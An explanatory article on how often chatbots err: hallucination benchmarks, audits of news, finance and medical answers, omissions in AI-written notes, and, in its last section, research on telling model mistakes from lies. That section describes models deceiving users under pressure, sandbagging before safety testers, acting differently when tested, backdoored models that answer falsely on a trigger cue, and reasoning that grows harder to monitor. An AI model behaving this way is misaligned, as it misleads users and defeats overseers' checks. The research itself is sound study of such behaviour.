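Comparisons like these are rough because the test questions have changed. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported a rate of 15% for Argon on the old questions. A month later, the same model's rate was 4% on the new questions, though its accuracy had barely changed (50% and 48%). A figure from this test is therefore hard to interpret without the test's version number.

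Developers could inflate their scores by training on the questions that Artificial Analysis has published. The company checked for this by comparing 86 models' net scores on published and unpublished questions, and the averages differed by only 0.2 points. So models probably know more than they did a year ago.

### With a document or a search engine

Many people use chatbots with a document attached or with web search on, so recall matters less to them. With a document, the relevant measure is the answer's faithfulness to it.

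In *A multilingual hallucination benchmark*, Thoresen and Smart (2026) gave models Wikipedia passages and asked questions whose answers appeared word for word in the text. To detect unsupported answers, they had GPT-5-mini write plausible false answers and trained a small classifier to find the altered words. An answer counted as a hallucination if the classifier flagged any part of it. Four open models with 12 to 70 billion parameters hallucinated in 1% to 3% of their English answers.

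Summaries give a model more chances to make errors. Voss cites a leaderboard run by the company Vectara, which in July 2026 listed hallucination rates on simple summaries of 7% for GPT-5.4 and 3.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Gemini 2.5 Flash is the older model, so a newer model doesn't necessarily hallucinate less.

Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) describes a test of six commercial chatbots with web search on, over two weeks in February 2026. The researchers wrote 2,100 multiple-choice questions from each day's stories in six regional BBC News services. Overall, 1,497 of 12,600 responses were wrong, or about 12%. Gemini 3 Flash did best, with 95.6% right.

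Most of the errors came from the search. In 39% of them the chatbot found nothing relevant enough, and in another 33% it found a different source on the same topic and answered from that. When a chatbot found a correct source, it almost always gave the correct answer.

Some of the answers counted as errors may not be false. For example, the researchers asked what share of the world's merchant sailors are Indian. The BBC's Hindi article gave 7%, but one chatbot found an industry website that gave 10–12% and answered 10%. The researchers marked this wrong because they used the BBC article as their standard. Several chatbots were also at a disadvantage because the BBC tries to stop AI companies from copying its articles. Claude 4.5 Sonnet never cited the BBC.

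Other features of the test made it easier than ordinary use. When the researchers removed the answer options, accuracy fell by 16 to 17 percentage points. It fell much further when they inserted a false detail into the question. Grok 4 answered 70% of these altered questions correctly, but GPT-5 answered only 19% correctly. Gemini 3 Pro pointed out 80% of the false details but answered only 55% of the questions correctly, so it sometimes identified the false detail and still got the answer wrong.

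Fable 5.2's 57%, the 1% to 3% for Wikipedia passages and the 12% for news should not be put in one ranking. The 57% is a share of only the answers that were not right, on hard questions with no help. The Wikipedia figure is a share of all answers, on easy questions with the text in front of the model. The news figure is also a share of all answers, but it counts a lucky guess as right. The underlying abilities also improve at different speeds. Google DeepMind (2025), which scores recall and search separately in its FACTS benchmark, reported that Gemini 3 Pro made 55% fewer errors than Gemini 2.5 Pro in search and 35% fewer in recall.

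### Audits of everyday answers

Benchmarks mostly use short questions with one correct answer. Auditors ask questions more like the ones people ask chatbots, and they grade the whole reply, usually on more than factual accuracy.

In December 2024, 45 BBC journalists graded how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered 100 questions about the news. They found significant issues in 51% of the answers, according to The Decoder's *AI assistants fail basic fact-checking in BBC news study*. The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, published a larger study in October 2025. Journalists at 22 broadcasters in 18 countries graded the same four chatbots and found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers.

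In the larger study, 20% of the answers had major problems with accuracy, such as hallucinated or outdated information. The 45% figure, which headlines tended to treat as a rate of false answers, also includes answers that the journalists marked down for poor sourcing, missing context, or mixing opinion with fact. These faults can mislead readers even when nothing in the answer is false. The study tested the free versions of the chatbots available in May and June 2025, and the companies have since replaced those models.

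Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, began regularly auditing chatbots in 2026. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, its staff asked several leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. The questions ranged from simple facts to disputed topics such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Fact-checkers graded the answers by hand for factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility, which includes balance on political questions. Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the main false claims behind the more sensitive questions. The most common weaknesses were outdated information and rules stated without the exceptions that apply in different parts of the UK.

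Twenty-two questions are too few to estimate an overall error rate, but asking them daily can reveal changes in a chatbot's answers that a larger one-off audit would miss. As the report's title suggests, a chatbot may get a question wrong one day and right the next. In one case, a model that had been giving a coherent answer stopped doing so.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) found the same kind of inconsistency on tasks that are easy for people, such as counting the mugs in a picture. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single attempt, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right every time across repeats and closely related versions of a task. Most of the wrong answers involved reading images, so the figures don't transfer directly to factual questions. But they suggest that one correct answer is weaker evidence of reliability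 than it seems.

In another trial, Full Fact asked chatbots about false claims circulating online and recorded 39 major errors in five months. For example, most of the models it asked said that an AI-generated picture of a broken aircraft window was real. The chatbots sometimes corrected themselves days later, often citing Full Fact's own articles. These questions are much harder than average because they concern new false claims, on which the web may have little reliable information at first. A count of errors is also a poor measure of how common they are.

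### Strict marking in finance and medicine

The worst recent figures come from finance. Saturn, a British company that supplies AI to financial advice firms, put 121 questions about money to 18 models and ran each question five times. Randall (2026) reports in *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds* that the 17 models still in use passed 43% of the time. Claude Opus 5 did best, with 61%.

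The headline is misleading because Saturn failed any answer that lacked a required figure, rule, warning or deadline, so many of the failures may have contained no false statement. Of the failures, 18% left out a figure, limit or deadline, and another 37% were incomplete in some other way. Fabricated rules accounted for 6% of the failures, or between 3% and 4% of all answers, and outdated guidance for about 1% of all answers.

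This strict standard is reasonable for someone about to act on the answer, since an omitted tax deadline can cost them as much as a wrong one. But it makes the results look much worse than ordinary marking would. Even on the easiest questions, which needed no calculation, the average pass rate was only 54%. The British consumer group Which? instead gave chatbots' answers on personal finance up to 20 marks for each of five qualities, including accuracy and clarity. An answer that omitted one deadline would lose some marks under this system but would fail Saturn's audit. Which? found the chatbots generally good at finding and summarising information, especially on simple questions such as how much the state pension is worth.

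Saturn also has a commercial interest in showing that general chatbots are bad at financial advice. That interest is less likely to have biased its comparison between models, because it applied the same rules to all of them. Free models failed 63% of the time and paid ones 49%. Results for the best models, which tend to get the most publicity, therefore understate how often the free versions fail.

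*How accurate are AI chatbots when we ask them a medical question?* (Houston, 2026) reports a test of ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek in which a fifth of the answers were "highly problematic". That rating depends on how serious the faults were, so it can't be compared with Saturn's 57% to decide whether chatbots are safer on health than on money. An answer with a small omission would fail Saturn's test without being highly problematic.

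The choice of questions can matter as much as the marking. *HalluScore*, the Arabic test with the sunset question, is an extreme case. It began with 1,500 questions, mostly written by native speakers told to look for common false beliefs, rare facts and unanswerable questions. The researchers discarded unclear questions, tried the rest on several models, and kept those most likely to cause hallucinations. They later added some that they had not tried on any model. Such a set is useful for finding weaknesses and comparing models, but the error rate on it will be far higher than on the questions Arabic speakers usually ask.

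### Errors that persist

Some errors recur in audits from different years that used different methods, so hard questions or old models alone probably do not explain them.

Some errors are outdated facts. Before the 2024 British election, a chatbot said that political parties must declare donations above £7,500. Reuters Institute's *How AI chatbots responded to questions about the 2024 UK election* points out that the threshold had risen to £11,180 in November 2023. Full Fact found the same type of error in 2026, when chatbots presented old figures as current or missed policy changes. Web search should help but doesn't remove the problem, because old pages stay online and may outnumber new ones for some time after a change.

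Rules that differ by place cause similar problems. England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland have different rules on many subjects, and Full Fact found that several chatbots gave a single answer as though it applied to all four. Such an answer may be accurate for most people in the UK, but the people it misleads can't tell from the text that it doesn't apply to them. Users who know that the rules differ can reduce the risk by saying where they live.

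Chatbots also do worse in some languages than in others. In the Stanford HAI study, average accuracy was 79% for questions from the BBC's Hindi service and between 89% and 91% for the other five services. Every chatbot did worst in Hindi. The researchers don't think the models have trouble understanding it. They blame the search, which often returned an English source on the same broad topic when it couldn't find the Hindi article. English Wikipedia was the source that chatbots cited most often in reply to Hindi questions, ahead of every Hindi news outlet. (All the queries came from servers in the United States, which may have made this worse.)

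Thoresen and Smart gave their models the right passage, so search can't explain the results. Four larger models hallucinated in 1% to 3% of English answers, 4% to 6% of German ones, 8% to 13% of Danish ones and 18% to 27% of Icelandic ones. A much smaller model hallucinated in 60% of its Icelandic answers. The rates were higher in languages in which the models had probably seen less text during training.

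The size of the gap is less certain. The classifier misjudged about one token in ten when the researchers tested it on Danish and German, and they warn that it may raise more false alarms in languages with less training text. The models were also fairly small by current standards, so the best commercial chatbots may do better in Icelandic. AA-Omniscience can't show whether they do, because it belongs to a set of tests that Artificial Analysis runs mainly in English.

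## What chatbots leave out

In Saturn's audit of financial answers, far more failures came from missing information than from invented rules. A checker can compare a false statement with the evidence, but an omission leaves nothing in the text to check. Every answer also leaves out nearly everything that is true, and the reader doesn't need most of it. So to find the missing information, Saturn first had to decide what a good answer about money contains.

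An omission is therefore a gap between an answer and some standard of what it should have contained. The standard may be a source document, an expert's list, or what the reader needs in order to make a decision. Changing it can change the result completely. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, describe a check of AI-written medical notes in which the share with something to report ranged from 27.8% to 96.5%, depending on the standard. (The researchers work at Composo, a company that makes tools for evaluating AI.)

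### Does it belong, and is it there?

In *OmitEHR*, Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) present software that looks for omissions when a language model summarises a patient's hospital stay. They ask separately whether a fact belongs in the summary and whether it is there.

The software learns what to include in a summary from what clinicians have included in the past. The researchers collected the records of 5,000 hospital stays, which contained 2.9 million sentences, and the summaries that clinicians had written. GPT-5-mini labelled each sentence by whether its content appeared in the summary. The content of about 36% of the sentences did, directly or indirectly. The researchers then trained a smaller model on these labels to predict which sentences a clinician would include.

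For the second question, a language model takes the sentences that most deserve a place and looks for each one in the new summary. Those it can't find are the candidate omissions:

*O*(*B*) = Top<sub>*K*</sub>(*S*) ∩ {*s* ∈ *S* : cov(*s*, *B*) = 0}

Here *S* is the set of sentences in the record and *B* is the new summary. Top<sub>*K*</sub>(*S*) contains the *K* sentences that a clinician would be most likely to include, and the researchers set *K* to 100. The function cov is 2 if the summary states the sentence's content, 1 if it reflects that content indirectly, and 0 if it does neither.

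Two doctors reviewed OmitEHR's top ten candidate omissions for each of 25 hospital stays, along with ten from a rival method that used GPT-5-mini to rate importance directly. The doctors did not know which method had produced each candidate. At least one doctor confirmed an average of 5.6 omissions per summary from OmitEHR and 3.3 from the rival. Requiring only one doctor's agreement raises both figures, but the comparison suggests that past summaries are a better guide to what matters than a model's own ratings.

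However, the software learns what clinicians wrote, which may differ from what they should have written. If the doctors at a hospital regularly forgot to mention something, the software would learn to treat it as unimportant. When Fox and colleagues compared 98 clinician-written notes with transcripts of the consultations, they found at least one material discrepancy in every note. In the larger of the two collections they used, missing facts made up 56% of the discrepancies.

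Asking a model to judge importance without guidance is a poor alternative. In the same study, two leading models graded the importance of the same details, and their agreement was only 0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement reached 0.66 when two models had a written guide to the grades, but this was a different pair of models grading different details.

### Kinds of omission

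An answer can leave out a fact that belongs in it, as when one chatbot left the main test out of its account of the microphone array. It can also leave out a caveat, which is a limit on when the answer holds. Full Fact found many missing caveats where chatbots gave rules without the exceptions that apply in parts of the UK. An answer can leave out alternatives too. If someone asks how to treat a bad knee and the chatbot describes only surgery, they may never learn that exercise is an option.

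Summaries can change the meaning of a finding by leaving out details. Suppose a trial finds that a drug eased pain over six weeks in 40 men with arthritis. A summary might report that the drug eases pain. This leaves out the patients, the disease and the period, and the change from "eased" to "eases" turns one result into a general rule. Such a summary both omits details and makes an unsupported claim, so someone who checks each claim against the trial can catch the error. A missing alternative is harder to catch because every remaining claim is still correct.

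People drop qualifications too. In one clinician-written note that Fox and colleagues examined, "i think you've got a little contusion" (a bruise) became a definite diagnosis.

The kinds of omission overlap, and none of them shows why the chatbot left something out. It may lack the information, it may be keeping the answer short, or a company or government may have arranged for it to withhold the subject.

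### Omissions in medical advice

The most detailed measurements come from medicine, where specialists can set the standard. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2026) is based on questions that primary care doctors at Stanford sent to specialists about real patients. The researchers chose 100 cases in ten specialties and altered details to hide the patients' identities. They also made ten variants of each case in which the right advice stayed the same.

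To set the standard, the researchers asked eight language models for good and bad ways to handle each case. Physicians condensed the suggestions to 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug. Three physicians then rated every action from 1 to 9, which produced 12,747 ratings. A score of 7 or more meant the doctor should take the action, so an answer without it contained an omission. For a simple urinary infection, for example, a complete answer might include a urine test, an antibiotic, and advice on when to come back. A score of 3 or less meant that recommending the action was an error. An error counted as severe only if all three physicians rated it severe.

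The researchers tested 20 language models and four clinical tools that search medical sources before answering. The share of cases with potential for severe harm ranged from 2.9% to 24.6%, and the clinical tools had the lowest rates. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. An adviser who recommended nothing would have created potential for severe harm in 37% of cases. Every system was therefore safer than no advice, but the worst reduced such cases by only a third.

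These figures describe what could happen if a doctor treated the answer as a complete plan, not actual rates of injury. The automatic grader was also strict and often counted an action as missing when the answer only implied it. Many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a model may not treat as part of the question. Asking for a complete answer raised the scores of the general-purpose models but lowered those of the clinical tools.

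The test could also miss some omissions because language models suggested the actions. If all eight models overlooked something, it may be missing from the standard, and then no answer would lose marks for leaving it out.

Omissions also vary between models given the same question. *IatroBench* (2026) scores the harm from omissions in medical answers from 0 to 4. Nine of its scenarios concern harm reduction, which means making a risky activity safer for people who will do it anyway. GPT-5.2 averaged 1.8 on these, and Anthropic's Opus 0.7. In one scenario GPT-5.2 scored 4, the worst possible, while four of the other five models scored 1. Many of the scores come from a single response, so small differences mean little.

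### Good advice that doctors left out

A reader can also discard useful information that the chatbot did provide. Wu and colleagues had 101 American generalist physicians each write plans for six cases, two without AI, two with GPT-5.4 available, and two with any resources they liked. The same grader scored their plans.

Access to AI improved the plans, but the physicians still scored lower than many AI systems did alone. Some barely used the chatbot. Those who used it exchanged an average of 1.8 messages with it per case and left many of its good recommendations out of their plans. Adding every recommendation GPT-5.4 gave them, good or bad, would have raised their scores above the chatbot's, so the physicians must have included things that it missed.

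More complete answers score higher, which may make the physicians look worse than they are. A doctor who always tells patients when to come back may not bother to write it down. But the experiment shows that a more complete answer is not enough if the reader uses only part of it.

### Why models miss gaps

Language models can miss omissions even when they have the complete text to compare. Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) tested this in *AbsenceBench* with a task that a short computer program could do perfectly. They deleted about a tenth of the lines from poems, number sequences and proposed changes to software, then gave 14 models both versions and asked which lines were missing.

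The score combines the share of missing lines the model found with the share of lines it reported that were actually missing. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning, averaged 71.2 out of 100. No model scored above 40 on the software changes.

Three models found added lines much more easily than deleted ones. Each scored about 99.5 at finding lines from *Harry Potter* that the researchers had added to poems, but they scored 73.5, 32.8 and 30.2 at finding deleted lines. They also tended to do worse when fewer lines were missing, which suggests they may struggle to catch one missing warning in a long document.

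Fu and colleagues suggest that the cause is attention, the mechanism a language model uses to relate different parts of a text. As the model processes each token, it compares that token with others and draws most heavily on the best matches. Attention can pick out the tokens in an inserted line, but a deleted line leaves no tokens to find.

To test this, the researchers put a marker wherever they had deleted something. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score on the software changes rose from 35.7 to 64.9, and other scores rose too. These results support the explanation but don't prove it, because the marker also shows the model where to look, which would help any reader.

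These models date from early 2025. The website for *AbsenceBench: Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing* still ranked them highest in mid-2026, so it offers no evidence on newer models, which may do much better. But comparing two nearly identical texts is easier than noticing that an answer leaves something out when there is no complete version to compare it with.

### Language models as checkers

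Fox and colleagues tested whether LLM judges have the same weakness when they check medical notes. AI scribes listen to a consultation and draft the doctor's note. In three published audits, omissions made up 54% to 86% of the errors in such notes. The usual safeguard is a judge that reads the transcript and the note and reports problems.

The researchers built 500 pairs of notes and used 495 in the main tests. Each pair had an intact note and a copy with a single flaw. The flaw was a missing fact in 293 pairs and an added or altered fact in 202. Eight versions of the judge then assessed the notes. Some checked only whether the transcript supported the note, while others also checked whether the note was complete. The versions also differed in whether they gave a verdict or a score, and in whether they ran once or eight times.

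A judge got full credit for a pair if it gave the flawed note the lower score and half credit for a tie, so guessing would earn 0.5 on average. The eight versions of the judge earned 0.79 to 0.94 when content had been added or altered, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when content had been left out.

In practice, a judge sees one note and has no intact version to compare it with. In that setting, the yes-or-no judges that checked for completeness flagged 40% to 42% of the notes with omissions, but also 32% of the intact ones. Rewording the instructions, taking several votes and using software to search for a better prompt all failed to produce a usable detector. Letting a judge reason more raised one version's result on omissions from 0.57 to 0.67, but it also improved detection of additions, so the gap between the two remained.

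The weakness is less severe in some models. A judge from Google's Gemini family showed the same gap, but one version caught about a fifth of the omissions with few false alarms. People miss omissions too, though perhaps no more often than they miss other errors. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught about a quarter to a third of both omissions and factual errors. That was a different task, so the comparison is only suggestive.

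### Listing the facts first

"Is anything missing?" gives a judge nothing to search for. Fox and colleagues got better results by replacing that question with many smaller ones:

1. A model reads the transcript, but not the note, and lists the medically important facts. There are about 39 in a typical consultation.
2. Another model removes duplicates and facts that the transcript doesn't support. It grades the rest by importance as critical, supporting or peripheral.
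3. The judge looks for each fact in the note and marks it as present, partly present or absent.
4. The software flags the note if any critical fact is absent.

For example, suppose a woman phones her doctor about a cough. The doctor's note mentions the nine-day cough and leaves the allergies box empty. Under "treatment" it says "doxycycline for five days, as penicillin gives her a rash". A list of five facts from the call would produce these results:

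| Fact from the call | Importance | In the note? | Flag? |
|---|---|---|---|
| She has had a cough for nine days | Supporting | Yes | No |
| She is allergic to penicillin | Critical | Yes, but only under "treatment" | No |
| She takes warfarin, a blood thinner | Critical | No | Yes |
| The doctor prescribed doxycycline for five days | Critical | Yes | No |
| She works night shifts | Peripheral | No | No |

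The software flags the note for leaving out the warfarin, which matters because doxycycline can strengthen warfarin's effect and cause bleeding. It doesn't flag the missing night shifts, since a good note can leave them out. The results depend on which facts count. When Fox and colleagues extended the rule to supporting facts, it caught 59% of the notes with omissions but also flagged 36% of the intact ones.

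Scoring a note by the share of facts it covers is a poor way to detect omissions, because one missing fact out of 38 lowers the score by less than three points, and intact notes often lack a few minor facts too. On one part of the benchmark, the rule about critical facts caught 20.6% of notes with omissions, while a coverage score with the same false alarm rate caught 7.6%.

On the full set of 495 pairs, the four-step method caught 24.6% of the notes with omissions and falsely flagged 2.7% of the intact ones. The researchers also tried a single prompt that told a model to list and check the facts itself, with plenty of room to reason. This caught 36.9%, with 6.2% false alarms, at about a tenth of the cost per note. But it returned only a score, so a doctor would know that something might be missing but not what. Both methods are clear improvements, though they still missed most of the flawed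 notes.

These checks fail when the main statement of a fact is missing from a note but another mention remains. With the penicillin allergy, for example, the note would pass if the doctor added the warfarin, even though the allergies box would still be empty. The 495 pairs include 57 notes of this type. The four-step method flagged none of the 57, and the single prompt flagged four.

In 90% of these cases, the remaining mention of the information was under a different heading, where a nurse who looked only at the allergies box would miss it. It is debatable whether these are omissions, because someone who read the whole note would find the information. Fox and colleagues suggest checking each section of the note separately, but they haven't tested this.

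The task is also messier in practice than in the benchmark. On 261 notes from commercial scribes, the four-step method caught 51.7% of those with confirmed omissions, but it also flagged 22.4% of the notes that an earlier review had passed. Some of these flags may point to real omissions that the review missed. With a new threshold, the single prompt caught 32.2% of the notes with confirmed omissions and flagged 5.2% of those that had passed.

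The evaluation may also be circular, because the researchers used lists of facts both to build the benchmark and to check the notes. As a test, a physician reviewed ten notes on which the four-step method and the best ordinary judge disagreed, without knowing which had given which verdict. The physician sided with the four-step method every time, but was also an author of the paper. A separate fact-listing method with its own prompts did about as well at telling flawed notes from intact ones, which is better evidence that listing facts helps.

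Checking for missing facts doesn't reveal invented ones, because an invention leaves all the real facts in place. The four-step method's coverage score was worse at detecting added or altered content than any of the eight ordinary judges, so the method needs a separate check for false statements.

### Lists with missing answers

The method depends on a good list of facts, and models sometimes make poor lists. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave models 15 English words and a simple rule, such as "contains a double letter". The models did the task in two ways: listing all the words that fitted the rule, and answering yes or no for each word separately. Qwen2.5 72B, the largest model in the main series, scored 0.77 when it judged words separately and 0.48 when it made the list, where 1 is perfect. With whole numbers and rules such as "is even", it scored 1.00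 for judging and 0.79 for listing.

Lack of knowledge can't explain the difference, since the model had the same words and rule each time. Models could also write the rule as a short program almost perfectly, but they struggled to produce the whole list in one go. Reasoning before answering removed almost all of GPT-5.1's gap on the word task. Reasoning helped less reliably with writing software tests, where the model has to work out from a description what counts as correct.

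Chen and colleagues focused mainly on answer keys, which language models now often write. If a key omits an acceptable answer, a student who gives that answer loses the mark. Among 43,227 marked items from a system in real use, the keys omitted acceptable answers ten times as often as they included wrong ones, although this count relied on a language model's judgement.

Having a model review the answer key doesn't help much. When researchers planted wrong answers and removed right ones, models noticed the additions six to seven times as often as the removals. Some of those detections were luck, because models also flagged keys with no errors. After subtracting these false alarms, the detection rate was 30 percentage points for additions and 9 for removals, and the margin of error for removals included zero. Repeated review could therefore make a key worse by removing entries without restoring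 the missing ones.

The same problem probably affects people who ask a chatbot for all their options. A list of treatments can leave one out without looking incomplete, and asking the chatbot to check the list may not reveal the gap. A question about a particular treatment is easier for the model, but users can only ask it if they have heard of that treatment somewhere else.

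## How to tell a mistake from a lie

A chatbot may falsely claim that strong clinical evidence shows a supplement treats anxiety because the model lacks the facts, has learned to agree with users, or gains something if the user believes it. The claim reads the same in each case, so identifying the cause requires evidence beyond the claim itself.

The cause matters because the remedies differ. According to Shi and colleagues, better training signals and calibration can reduce errors that are side effects of training. A model that misleads people to advance an objective needs limits on that objective. It might also behave well whenever it recognises a test.

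### What counts as deception

Shi and colleagues' broad definition covers any output that systematically causes false beliefs, so it requires no theory of what goes on inside a machine. But it puts a chatbot that keeps getting a birthday wrong in the same class as one that hides its abilities from a safety tester.

One definition of lying, as opposed to deception, requires the model to internally represent its own statement as false. This excludes honest errors, but it also excludes true statements arranged to mislead, such as the one-sided figures for the sleeping tablet.

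In their survey *AI Deception*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025) call a signal deceptive if the receiver forms a belief that conflicts with the sender's own, acts reasonably on that belief, and thereby benefits or could benefit the sender. This approach comes from the study of animal signals, and it excludes hallucinations because the model gains nothing from them. However, it is hard to say what counts as a gain for a chatbot. The definition is also meant to avoid assumptions about mental states, yet it refers to what the sender believes.

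Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, use the strictest of the four definitions. For them, strategic deception is a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in order to achieve some outcome. The definitions give different verdicts on the same cases:

| Case | Causes false beliefs | Model represents it as false | Benefits the model | Aims at a false belief |
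|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model lacks the facts about the supplement | Yes, if it keeps happening | No | No | No |
| It has learned to agree, although it represents the evidence as weak | Yes | Yes | Only if approval counts as a benefit | No |
| It exaggerates the evidence to keep the user engaged | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| It selects true findings to keep the user engaged | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
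| It writes a dishonest salesman's lines for a story | No | Disputed | No | No |

### Whether a model has beliefs

Three of these definitions refer to what a model believes or intends, but it is debatable whether a model believes or intends anything. Smith and colleagues adopt the philosopher Daniel Dennett's practical view that a system has a belief to the extent that assuming so helps predict what it does. Programmers already reason this way when a chatbot keeps suggesting commands for the wrong tool. They may decide that it "thinks" the project uses that tool, correct it in the prompt, and get the right commands. Some philosophers say that a believer must also have some internal structure that corresponds to the belief.

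A chatbot's behaviour reveals less about its beliefs than an animal's does. An animal usually wants food, safety or a mate, so its actions reveal a lot about what it believes. Nobody knows what goals, if any, a language model has, and its apparent beliefs change with the prompt. In a conversation, its only actions are its words, so if it contradicts itself, no other behaviour shows which statement it believes. A model that also runs software provides better evidence, because its actions can contradict its words.

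Researchers can distinguish a mistaken model from a lying one by asking whether the model represents its statement as false. This leaves open whether the model has a mind. Simply counting false statements would also avoid talk of beliefs, but it would not separate mistakes from lies.

### Changing the incentive

A dog whines at the door as if it needs the toilet, then goes out and plays in the garden. It may understand what its owner will think, or it may have learned only that whining gets the door opened. Smith and colleagues suggest watching what the dog does when its owner is obviously sceptical. If it carries on regardless, it is probably acting out of habit, but if it changes tactics, it may be tracking the owner's beliefs.

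A tester could run a similar test with the supplement, telling the model in one system prompt that the operator earns money from each sale and in another that it earns nothing. If the false claim appeared only with the first prompt, ignorance could not fully explain it, because the model would have the same medical knowledge in both cases.

A model can give a false answer in response to a cue without planning to mislead anyone, because training can attach the answer to the cue. Smith and colleagues mention a model that researchers trained to give wrong answers to users called Alice. Changing the name changes the answer, but the model probably isn't trying to make Alice believe anything in particular. Testers therefore need several variations of the test, including some in which a lie would achieve nothing.

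Changing the incentive can also have an unintended effect. In an early version of one test, a user asked a multiple-choice question about a virus, said that the right answer would help to build a weapon, and demanded a single letter. Google's Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter, as if lying to prevent harm, but frequently added that it was deliberately trying to disrupt the user's plan. Smith and colleagues think the model was probably combining a refusal with the instruction to give one letter, though they say it may have been a failed attempt to deceive.

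### Reading the written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. If this text states a plan to mislead the user, there is usually little doubt that the answer is a lie. Models in 2025 struggled to carry out complicated plans without writing them down, so an elaborate deception would normally have shown up in the chain of thought.

Not finding such a plan proves much less, since a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect how it reached its answer. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, recommended monitoring this reasoning but warned that the opportunity to do so might be fragile. That opportunity does seem to be shrinking. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems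 without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

### Comparing neutral and pressured answers

Most tests of truthfulness compare an answer only with the facts, so they can't separate a lie from an error. MASK, a benchmark that Ren and colleagues introduced in 2025, also compares the answer with what the model appears to believe. It prompts the model about a claim in a neutral setting and treats the response as the model's belief. It then prompts the model in a setting that encourages a false answer, for example by giving it a role with a reason to hide the truth.

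A model is accurate if its belief matches the facts, and honest if its answer under pressure matches its belief. A model that wrongly rates the evidence for the supplement as strong, both in the neutral setting and when it plays a salesman, is inaccurate but honest. If it rates the evidence as weak in the neutral setting and strong only when it plays a salesman, it is accurate but dishonest.

*Confidently Deceptive* (Asad, Obadinma and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models on 334 MASK items. GPT-5-Nano read each model's reasoning and answer and flagged attempts to mislead, in place of MASK's own scoring. When the instructions did not ask for a false answer, it flagged 27% of responses from Qwen3-32B, 22% from GLM-4.7-Flash and 8% from GPT-OSS-20B.

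Smith and colleagues doubt that MASK reliably identifies lies, because the model may be role-playing. One scenario casts the model as a secret service agent with a security breach to hide, and the President asks whether the documents are safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro said they were, but it also described its own posture and facial expression, as a novelist would describe a character's. If the model was writing fiction, the agent's false answer was part of the story and not a lie to the user.

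When the researchers asked several Google models about the prompts, all but Gemma found most types of MASK prompt much less plausible than system prompts from real users. Gemini 2.5 Pro often guessed that the author was an AI safety researcher. (Asking the question may itself have made the model more suspicious.)

The neutral answer may also be a poor guide to what the model believes under pressure. When a system prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, it claimed to be Qwen and was very hard to dissuade. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have the same effect. After a MASK prompt, Gemini almost always returned to its real identity when told to stop role-playing. Smith and colleagues infer that telling Gemini it was Qwen had changed what it believed about itself, which would make its false answer sincere.

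These objections weaken MASK more as a source of labelled lies than as a rough measure of how models behave under pressure, which was its original purpose. A customer who buys the supplement because of what a chatbot said is misled even if the chatbot was only playing a role.

Asad and colleagues also asked the models to rate how likely each answer was to be correct and how firmly they could defend it. Models often rated their deceptive answers higher for defensibility than for correctness. Human readers who compared pairs of deceptive answers said in 78% of cases that they would be more likely to follow the one the model had rated as easier to defend.

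The correctness rating was a useful warning sign. A randomly chosen deceptive answer should have a lower rating than a randomly chosen non-deceptive one up to 99% of the time when the instructions demanded a falsehood, and up to 89% when they did not. But a model labelled the answers as deceptive or not by reading the written reasoning, so these figures are weak evidence of how well the rating detects deception that leaves no trace there.

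The rating was less useful for models trained to give false answers. The researchers tested models that others had trained to answer wrongly when a message contained an irrelevant cue, such as a morning timestamp. Some of these models rated their false answers as very likely to be correct. Either the training had changed what the models represented as true, or it had changed their ratings as well as their answers.

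### Deception on ordinary prompts

MASK's prompts supply a reason to lie, but *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (Wu, Du and colleagues, 2025) looks for deception without one. Each question lists which invented people can contact which others, and asks whether the first person in a chain can reach the last. Some chains are complete, and others are missing one link. For example, if Lucy can contact Brenda, Brenda can contact Brandon, and Anna can contact Alice, then Lucy can't reach Alice because Brandon has no link to Anna.

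After each question about a broken chain, the researchers asked about a shorter stretch that contained the same gap. They treated the answer to this easier question as the model's belief, and the answer to the longer question as its statement. They tested 16 models on chains of 3 to 80 people, with 1,000 questions of each type at each of seven lengths.

Their "deceptive intention" score, ρ, measures whether a model favours one conclusion over the other:

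ρ = log √((*a* / *b*) × (*a*′ / *b*′))

Here *a* is the share of complete chains that the model gets right, and *b* is the share of broken chains it gets right. *a*′ and *b*′ are the same shares for questions that ask whether the first person *cannot* reach the last. Including them cancels out any general tendency to say "yes". A ρ of zero means no preference. A model that is right on 90% of complete chains and 60% of broken ones, in both wordings, has a ρ of log 1.5, or about 0.41.

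The "deceptive behaviour" score, δ, is the probability that the model gets the long question wrong and the short one right. The researchers again combine the scores for the two wordings by taking the square root of their product.

A high value of either score alone can have an innocent explanation. A model with a consistent false belief would have a high ρ, and one that guesses on long questions would have a high δ. Wu and colleagues argue that high values of both are strong evidence of deception.

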